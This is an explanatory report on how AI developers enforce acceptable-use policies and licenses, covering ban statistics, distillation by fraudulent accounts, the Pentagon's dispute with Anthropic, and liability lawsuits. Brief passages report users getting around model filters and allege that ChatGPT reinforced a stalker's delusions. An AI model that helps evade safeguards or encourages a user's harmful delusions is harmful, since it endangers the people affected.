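Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 a year earlier. The table also covers the second halves of 2024 and 2025. The figures for those periods come from Anthropic, except the number of bans in the second half of 2025, which comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to their accounts, quoting Anthropic's page.

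| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two rows, and Anthropic's page gives no reason for the increase. The total mixes different kinds of violation. The company's reports up to August 2025 describe bans for breaking the usage policy, while later reports also mention breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. A student who opens an account from an unsupported country for homework help may therefore count the same as a fraudster. This wider description can't account for the jump in 2026, because it was already in the report for late 2025.

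Even if every report to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 had led to a separate ban, those bans would be only about one in 750 of the total. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the rest.

The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. The 42,000 successful appeals are probably too low an estimate, since some innocent users give up and reviewers sometimes reject a good case. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

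The success rate of appeals also tripled in 2026. Either the bans became less accurate, Anthropic became more willing to reverse them, or the mix of people appealing changed.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. No AI Lockout, which is not a neutral group, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", while a public complaint can sometimes get a company's attention. This matters for enforcement as well as fairness, because a provider that can't correct its mistakes quickly has a reason to ban only in the clearest cases, which lets more misuse through.

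### Why a count of bans doesn't measure prevented harm

A ban count measures how much enforcement a company does. Like a count of misuse reports, it can rise just because the service has more users or better detection. A company that banned nobody might have customers who follow the policy, or it might not be checking for violations.

The number of banned accounts can fall when enforcement improves. Suppose a fraudster opens 50 accounts, one after another, and the company bans them all. The next year, the company adds a sign-up check that stops the fraudster from opening a second account. Bans fall from 50 to one, although the service is safer.

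Most bans also come after a violation, so the harm may already have happened. A ban can prevent the next violation, depending on what the person does afterward. Someone who loses access to Claude may give up, open another account, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, and the number of bans recorded is the same in each case.

A provider could learn more from a randomized trial of its penalties. For minor violations, it could randomly assign users a warning or a one-week suspension, then compare how often each group broke the rules again. Finding, for example, that warned users were half as likely as suspended users to repeat the violation would be much more useful than a total of 11.4 million.

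### People who come back under other names

Closing an account does little if the user can open another with a new email address. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for a few uses of Claude, partly to enforce its policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return, but they also require honest users to give a company more personal information, and a determined user may be able to rent or steal someone else's identity.

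The best-documented cases of people returning after bans involve distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Most developers forbid customers to do this with their models. In Klyman's comparison, six policies explicitly banned training other models on the developer's output, and another 16 banned using the service to build a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It described networks of resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning them all would have added that many to the ban count while interrupting only one operation.

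In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The agencies may also have been describing conduct from before February. But if the accusations are right, the companies had a strong commercial reason to ignore the terms, and using false names protected them from most consequences.

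### A customer that Anthropic could identify

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a very different kind of customer. It was easy to identify and had lawyers and a contract. It also used Claude in a way that left Anthropic with almost none of its usual means of enforcement.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the August 2026 order, Judge Rita Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see directly how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic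 had no access to the scores.

In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

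On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

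Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, which ruled differently. On August 27, Judge Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

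On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. For now, the department can exclude Claude from its systems.

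The dispute is good evidence that a written limit can matter to a customer that nobody is watching. The department spent months trying to remove two restrictions, even though it could have signed the contract and ignored them without Anthropic seeing. Its officials and contractors probably expected to follow the contract, or at least worried about what would happen if they broke it.

Other explanations are possible. Hegseth objected in principle to a supplier having a "veto", and the majority's concern about shutdowns covers the model's behavior as well as the contract's terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude after the department deployed it. This makes deliberate interference by the company less plausible but doesn't rule out refusals by the model.

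There is also no evidence that the two restrictions prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The restrictions constrained the department only while it wanted Claude on Anthropic's terms, and if it did want to use AI for a prohibited purpose, it could probably find a supplier that allowed it.

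The companies accused of distillation had also agreed to written terms, at least by opening accounts. But they could hide who they were and switch to another account when Anthropic closed one. The department couldn't do either, so it had to argue about the rule openly. An acceptable-use policy is therefore likely to affect customers most when they use their own names and would lose something by breaking it.

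### Safety researchers

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behavior are often customers of this kind. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, they have to send it requests much like those of a person who wants one, and a detector may not be able to tell the two kinds of request apart.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that acceptable-use policies and their enforcement discourage researchers from testing AI models. A researcher who loses an account may lose months of work and fear a lawsuit, while a fraudster can open another account the same day. Klyman reports that none of the seven major developers examined had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such research.

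The argument is convincing about incentives, but the amount of research lost is harder to estimate because studies that researchers decide not to start leave no record. Some developers apparently share the concern. Klyman suggests that some models intended for research have no acceptable-use policy because one might discourage people from testing their safety.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two conditional protections for researchers, because an exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. The second is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts. To make the second workable, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal after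 a suspension.

The legal protection has made more progress. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to give them limited exemptions from terms of service that would prevent their research. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can make these promises only for its own systems.

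The safe-harbor question in the 2025 Transparency Index covers only whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. A company could earn that point and still close a researcher's account. Most academics are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued, so protection against account closure matters more to them. Without it, a doctoral student whose account is closed during an experiment has to use the same appeal form as the people who filed those 398,000 appeals.

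## Whether a developer can enforce its terms in court

A developer that releases model weights cannot cut off a user who breaks the license, so its main legal option is to sue. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that such a developer would often lose in an American court.

### Copyright in model weights

A copyright license gives permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a program. The owner can limit that permission and sue people who go beyond it. If nobody owns a copyright in the work, people can copy it without permission, so they gain nothing by agreeing to a license's limits.

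Henderson and Lemley think American copyright probably doesn't protect most model weights. It protects only what a human author creates, and since 2023 the Copyright Office has declined to register text or images that a machine produced from a prompt alone. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights, because developers choose the training data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

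Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights, though they don't consider the question settled. One objection is that copying a compiled program is infringement, even though it too is a long string of numbers that no human wrote directly. They answer that a compiler translates code that programmers wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original.

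Developers also have weak claims to most of what surrounds the weights. They rarely own their training data, and a developer that called its weights a copy of that data would be helping the writers and newspapers who are suing AI companies for copying their work. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can easily replace that software. Most developers disclaim ownership of the model's output or assign any rights in it to the user.

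### What open-source cases show

American courts enforce the terms of free licenses when the licensed work is copyrighted. In the leading case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned free software for controlling model trains, a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source license can be "enforceable copyright conditions". A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who breaks it is copying without permission and the owner can sue for infringement. If a term is only a covenant, meaning a promise that accompanies the permission, the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

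Even if copyright protects weights, a ban on harassment might be only a covenant. In a 2010 case involving the game company Blizzard, another appeals court required a condition to be linked to the rights that copyright gives an owner, such as control over copying. Harassing someone with a model's output has little to do with copying the model. A duty to pass on the license when sharing the model is more likely to count as a condition, because it governs distribution.

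### Contract claims

A developer without a copyright can still argue that the user broke a contract, but it first has to show that the user agreed to one. Courts generally enforce terms that people accept by clicking a button, but usually not terms that a website merely links to. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require users to click to accept the terms, but Henderson and Lemley found a web page for using Stable Diffusion that showed no terms.

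The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts are governed by state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims. It can do so even when the material has no copyright, because Congress left some material free for everyone to copy and a company could otherwise use a contract to restrict copying.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law blocks a claim that someone broke a product's terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court based in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only people who agree to it. In 2022, the court based in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright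 in the lyrics, and the court saw the claim as an attempt to control copying.

Some judges also ask whether a contract would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. In 2024 a federal judge in California used this reasoning against the social network X, which had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts. The judge wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

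Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce terms that forbid customers to train a competing model on a model's output. Such terms closely resemble the ones Genius relied on, and courts may also consider them anticompetitive. Courts are more likely to enforce terms on responsible use. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy, and a ban on malware protects public safety, so a court could see both as different from control over copying. A specific term, such as a ban on malware, should also do better than a vague one, such as BLOOM's ban on disparaging others. But Henderson and Lemley warn that even terms on responsible use could fail if other courts adopt the California judge's reasoning.

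A developer that proves a breach still has to show how much money it lost as a result. This may be hard if it gave the model away for free.

### Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks

For years, companies used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, to sue people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who strips the safety filter from a downloaded model is in a similar position, since the developer has already given them the whole file.

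The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works. Model weights that anyone may download have no such lock. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's refusals, whether by rewording a request or by retraining the model, doesn't count as breaking such a lock.

### A re-uploaded model used for harassment

Suppose A downloads an image model and clicks to accept its license, which forbids harassment and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the same limits. A then uploads a copy without the license. B, who has never seen the license, downloads that copy and uses it to make humiliating pictures of a coworker. The table shows what the developer could claim.

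| Claim | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The best claim, unless copyright law overrides it | None, because B agreed to nothing |
| Copyright infringement | Only if the weights have copyright and passing on the license is a condition | Only if the weights have copyright, in which case B copied them without permission |
| Hacking | Very unlikely, since A was allowed to download the model | Very unlikely, since B never entered the developer's computers |
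| Breaking a digital lock | Very unlikely, since there was no lock | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

The developer has trouble because A and B broke different rules. B broke the ban on harassment, which courts are more likely to uphold, but never agreed to it. A did agree to pass on the license. That duty concerns distribution, which helps it count as a copyright condition but makes it vulnerable as a contract term, because a court that follows the Genius decision might well say that copyright law overrides it.

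Even if a developer wins a court order to remove an unofficial copy of its tool, the order won't affect people who have already downloaded that copy. Meta had this problem in 2023, when it sent copyright complaints to get unofficial copies of its Llama model taken down. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as copies spread and people began contesting the complaints.

The coworker has better options than the developer. Depending on the place and the pictures, the coworker might sue B for defamation or invasion of privacy, or ask the police to bring charges. None of this requires B to have accepted a license. Public authorities can also sue, as the San Francisco City Attorney did in August 2024 against the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, in which lawmakers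 decide which uses of AI are harmful and public officials or victims enforce the law.

### How far the argument goes

Henderson and Lemley concede that some courts, especially those that follow *ProCD*, might enforce a narrow responsible-use term against a person who had accepted it. No drafter of a responsible AI license appears to have published a detailed reply to Henderson and Lemley. A drafter could reasonably answer that a license can change what people do even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

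Henderson and Lemley also partly accept this. They note that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law wouldn't enforce. The Japanese team that rebuilt a whole dataset to avoid doubts about the Llama license showed this kind of caution.

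But Henderson and Lemley also worry that unenforceable terms deter people whom the developer has no good reason to stop, such as safety researchers. Newman and Sawicki propose voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Adopting that proposal would give developers a strong reason to keep their lists of forbidden uses short.

The argument is also mostly about American law. Legal scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights in the EU and Canada, but a developer might still have a stronger claim in the EU because, unlike the United States, it has a separate right that protects investment in databases. Weights fit that right poorly, though, because it covers collections of items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means almost nothing alone.

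A developer could probably be more confident suing in Europe than in New York when a user breaks terms they accepted. In a 2015 case brought by the airline Ryanair, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database law doesn't prevent the owner of a legally unprotected database from limiting its use by contract. The developer still couldn't sue someone for breaking a contract they had never accepted.

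### Developers that have sued

In an article published in June 2025, Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). That claim needs some qualification, because Microsoft had sued a group that misused its AI image service in December 2024.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole customers' access keys to the Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. The group allegedly used its own software to get around the filters and made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the group resold access to others and that the company's terms of use prohibited all this.

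The complaint describes those terms at length but doesn't include a claim for breach of contract. Microsoft relied on these grounds instead:

| Legal ground | What Microsoft alleged |
|---|---|
| Hacking | The group entered its computers with stolen keys |
| Breaking digital locks | The group got past the keys and filters protecting Microsoft's own Azure software |
| Trademark law | Hidden data in the images named Microsoft as their source |
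| Racketeering | The group ran a continuing scheme of fraud |
| Trespass | The group burdened Microsoft's computers |
| Interference with contracts | The group used up services that customers had paid for |

Microsoft asked for damages and an injunction. It alleged at least 2,500 violations for breaking digital locks and, as an alternative to its actual losses, sought $200 to $2,500 for each, or at least $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. This claim relied on Microsoft's copyright in its software, so the case doesn't test whether anyone can own the weights of an image model.

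Three of the users Microsoft sued had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. The case is mainly about unauthorized access, and Microsoft could have brought most of it even if the group had made only harmless images. Henderson and Lemley's claim is still narrowly correct, because Microsoft hosted OpenAI's image model and didn't sue for breach of its terms. They also anticipated this kind of case, writing that developers would have stronger claims against people who bypass a login.

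Microsoft probably left out a contract claim because the group had used stolen keys to enter through other people's accounts, so it would have been hard to show that its members had agreed to any terms. Microsoft did sue for breach of contract in a separate case described by internetcases. The defendants in that case had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts themselves to get certificates that make malware look like trustworthy software.

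The AI lawsuit probably stopped little misuse directly. Microsoft canceled the group's stolen keys in September 2024, three months before it sued, and says the group would otherwise have kept using them. A judge later let Microsoft seize a website the group had used, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The four named defendants appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam, so Microsoft may struggle to collect damages. Naming them publicly may have worried others in the same business, but nobody has measured that.

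A 2026 case is closer to what Henderson and Lemley had in mind. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using the model to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI was itself being sued over such images, and Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) notes that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted the trend of using Grok to undress people in pictures.

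xAI's lawsuit probably adds little deterrence, because anyone who makes such material already risks prison. It also can't settle whether licenses for downloadable models are enforceable, since Grok runs on xAI's computers and the company can point to an account.

Developers also have a reason to avoid these cases because many of them trained their models on websites whose terms forbid automated copying. If a developer persuades a court to enforce its own terms strictly, the owners of those websites can cite the decision against it.

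### California's license rule

California's AI Transparency Act makes one license term compulsory. The act applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers of these services must put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems generate. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the label must, where feasible, identify the provider and the system, and that it must be very difficult to remove.

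Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add this label. If the provider learns that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

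The Act was due to apply from January 1, 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment signed on October 13, 2025, moved the date to August 2, 2026, and Morgan Lewis confirms that the rules took effect that day. A provider that breaks them faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and the National Law Review notes that each day counts as a separate violation. Revoking one license ten days late could therefore cost a provider $50,000.

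Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying too heavily on license terms. They doubt that providers could enforce the required term and think licensees would have little incentive to comply. Their view is somewhat too pessimistic, because the Act itself requires a licensee to stop using the model after revocation, whether or not the weights have copyright. But the provider has to revoke the license only if it knows about the change, so it has little reason to look for changes.

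The rule also works poorly for re-uploaded copies. If A disabled the label before sharing the model, the provider could revoke A's license, but B has no license to revoke. The 2025 amendment may help. According to LexBlog, it extends the Act to large online platforms and to those who distribute the source code of generative AI systems, though these duties start later, on January 1, 2027, for large platforms, according to Orrick. Such duties can apply to a website that hosts A's copy even though neither A nor B has promised the developer anything about it.

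## Whether disclaimers protect the developer from liability

Most makers of dual-use tools will never sue a user. They write disclaimers mainly for lawsuits in which they are the defendant.

A customer might sue a voice-cloning company for leaking the customer's recordings. A grandmother might sue it because a fraudster used its program to imitate her grandson, and a prosecutor might charge the company's owner with helping the fraudster.

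A disclaimer protects the developer most against the customer, who accepted it as part of a contract. A third party harmed by the tool accepted nothing, so they can't have given up their right to sue. A prosecutor acts for the public, and a seller and a buyer can't make a crime legal by agreeing that it is. In a third party's lawsuit or a prosecution, the disclaimer matters only as evidence, which may support either the claim that the developer was careful or the claim that it knew exactly what some of its customers would do.

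### Claims by the tool's own users

AI companies use their terms to replace many of the legal rules that would otherwise govern a dispute with a user. The table shows how common some of these terms were among the 86 AI tools Newman and Sawicki examined.

| What the terms do | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 97.7% |
| Rule out whole categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Give up claims for negligence | 84.9% |
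| Fix or cap the amount of damages | 83.7% |
| Cancel earlier promises and statements | 67.4% |
| Require arbitration | 54.7% |
| Bar class actions | 51.2% |

Caps on damages and bans on class actions reinforce each other. Adobe's terms for its image generator, for example, limit damages to $100 or what the user paid over three months, whichever is greater. Few lawyers would take one user's case for so little money. A class action could combine thousands of small claims, but about half of the tools' terms forbid class actions.

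Newman and Sawicki report that American courts generally enforce waivers of negligence claims, and do so increasingly often. Some AI companies go further and disclaim liability for anything that results from using the tool. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a broad disclaimer. Companies may still benefit from an unenforceable term, because a user who reads it after an injury may decide not to sue.

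Physical injury is an important exception. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, takes the position that a disclaimer doesn't bar a valid product-liability claim when a new product injures someone. If a chatbot is a product rather than a service, then, a waiver that would defeat an ordinary negligence claim may fail. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design, but American courts have not settled whether chatbots are products.

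### Claims by people who never agreed to anything

Helen Henningsen was hurt when the steering of her new car failed. Her husband had signed a purchase contract that limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts. In 1960 the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce the limit and let her sue the maker, although she had no contract with it.

Many AI companies' terms require users to indemnify the company, but this doesn't stop an outsider from suing it either. The clause only lets the company try to recover its losses from the user afterward. A large business customer might be able to pay, but a fraudster will probably have disappeared, and a teenager who cloned a classmate's voice has little money.

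An outsider still has to prove that the maker did something wrong, such as failing to warn. Under American product law, a maker generally has to warn about dangers it knows or should know about, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee, but usually not about obvious ones. A fraudster already knows that a cloned voice can fool people, so a missing warning probably didn't cause the fraud. The grandmother's lawyer would do better to argue that the program should have had a safer design.

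A warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. The best-known example is *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A label on a 16-inch tire warned mechanics never to mount it on a slightly larger rim and included a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. Roberto Martinez mounted the tire on a larger rim anyway, and it exploded. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld a verdict against the maker because competitors were already using a safer design. The court rejected the older idea that a maker who gives an adequate warning can assume that people will follow it.

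If this rule applies to software, a disclaimer should protect a developer less when a practical safeguard exists. Resemble AI's hosted service checked a customer's live recording against the other clips, so a competitor that only asks customers to be honest would have trouble arguing that no better safeguard was possible. Fortra could make that argument more easily about Cobalt Strike, because a harmless version would be useless to people who use it to test networks.

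The outsider also has to connect the maker to a crime someone else chose to commit. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's responsibility alone, unless the maker could have foreseen it. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could make these arguments even if it had no terms of use.

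A developer will find it harder to argue that a crime was unforeseeable if somebody had reported the danger. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that she had filed an abuse notice, and that OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. A judge ordered that the account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If her allegation is true, OpenAI's power to suspend users will probably help her case, because it shows that the company could have acted.

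### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes disclaimers even weaker against people injured by defective software. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, so the previous rules still apply to older software.

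Under Article 15 of the new EU directive, a maker can't limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. The EU's 1985 law on defective products had a similar bar, but its application to software was uncertain. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. The preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, adds that software counts whether people download it or use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. Information and "mere source code" are not products.

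A warning can help the maker, because a court has to consider a product's labeling and instructions when deciding whether the product was defective. But the court must also consider "reasonably foreseeable use", and the maker can foresee that some people will ignore its warnings.

Article 13 matters most for dual-use tools because it preserves the maker's full liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A voice-cloning company with a defective consent check couldn't reduce the victim's claim by blaming the fraudster. It could still seek a reduction if the injured person was at fault, for example by arguing that a user brought the harm on himself.

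The grandmother might still get nothing. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Money she sent to a fraudster probably doesn't fit any of these. She would also have to show that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A program that clones voices accurately is working as its maker intended, so courts will have to decide whether the lack of a consent check makes it defective.

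Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developers make and supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who maintains a security tool would probably qualify. A company that gives away its model to attract customers might not, because under the directive supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. Requiring contact details before a download, as Resemble AI does, could therefore weaken a company's claim to the exemption.

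Use limits in a license could have a similar effect. The Open Source Initiative doesn't regard software with such limits as open source, and a court that took the same view might decide that a model under a responsible AI license doesn't qualify for the exemption. Oddly, the developer would then face more liability for having tried to forbid misuse. No court has ruled on the question.

### OpenAI's terms in the Raine case

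The most prominent case testing whether terms of use protect a developer from liability began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

In November OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms and deliberately bypassed the safety filters, The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's argument that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had at least contributed to the harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

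OpenAI's terms are a weak defense as a contract, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and lets their heirs do so if they die. The terms are more useful as evidence that Raine misused the product, but California's standard jury instructions accept misuse as a complete defense only when it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such use.

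Even when misuse isn't a complete defense, it can reduce the damages, because California juries may divide responsibility between a maker and an injured user. But jurors may hesitate to put much of the blame on a suicidal 16-year-old for breaking terms of use that almost nobody opens. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That is probably better evidence for the company than the terms, because it concerns what the product did. The family could answer that a system able to recognize the danger 100 times should also have ended the conversations.

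No court appears to have ruled yet on whether breaking the terms is a defense. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated. The families were still suing when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on December 1.

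### How the states treat OpenAI's statements

At least ten US states sued OpenAI in 2026. The states never accepted its terms of use, so a user's agreement to arbitrate or to limit damages to $100 doesn't bind them. In 2002, the US Supreme Court similarly held that a worker's agreement to arbitrate didn't bind a federal agency suing the employer.

The states mostly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Eight of them filed coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states treat the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a false appearance of safety. Ratings that were supposed to keep children away, or at least reassure parents, have thus become part of the case against the company. The states also say in their complaints that some of the safeguards are easy to get around.

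The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, also uses a warning against the developer. In a 2023 technical report, OpenAI disclosed that its model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe input. Florida cites this as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger, while also accusing it of failing to warn consumers. The two accusations are consistent, since few ordinary users read technical reports. Florida also objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as a helper with health and business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. ChatGPT's screen has long carried a small notice about mistakes, but under American consumer law, fine print usually doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement.

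Oregon sued over ChatGPT in November, seeking $2 billion. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges inadequate age checks and parental controls, and links these failings to a school shooting in British Columbia. A minimum age in the terms of use would be a weak defense, because Oregon alleges that the developer didn't adequately check users' ages.

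These are all allegations, and the states may lose. OpenAI could still show that its safety claims were accurate or that its products didn't cause the harm.

### Sellers convicted despite their disclaimers

Selling a tool that criminals use is usually not a crime in the United States. To convict a seller of helping with a computer crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the seller knew about the crime and meant to help. A disclaimer is some evidence that the seller didn't mean to help, but a court can weigh it against everything else the seller said and did.

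Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He said he made it for people such as school administrators and parents. He forbade illegal use and sometimes disabled the copies of customers he thought were misusing it. But he sold it on Hack Forums, where many buyers were interested in breaking into computers. The program could also secretly record what a victim typed and turn on the victim's webcam. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he knew some of his customers meant to use it maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

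Huddleston's case worried developers of security tools because he had not broken into anyone's computer himself. It shows that even partly enforcing a ban may not protect a seller who knowingly keeps selling to criminals. But Huddleston pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how much weight his enforcement deserved.

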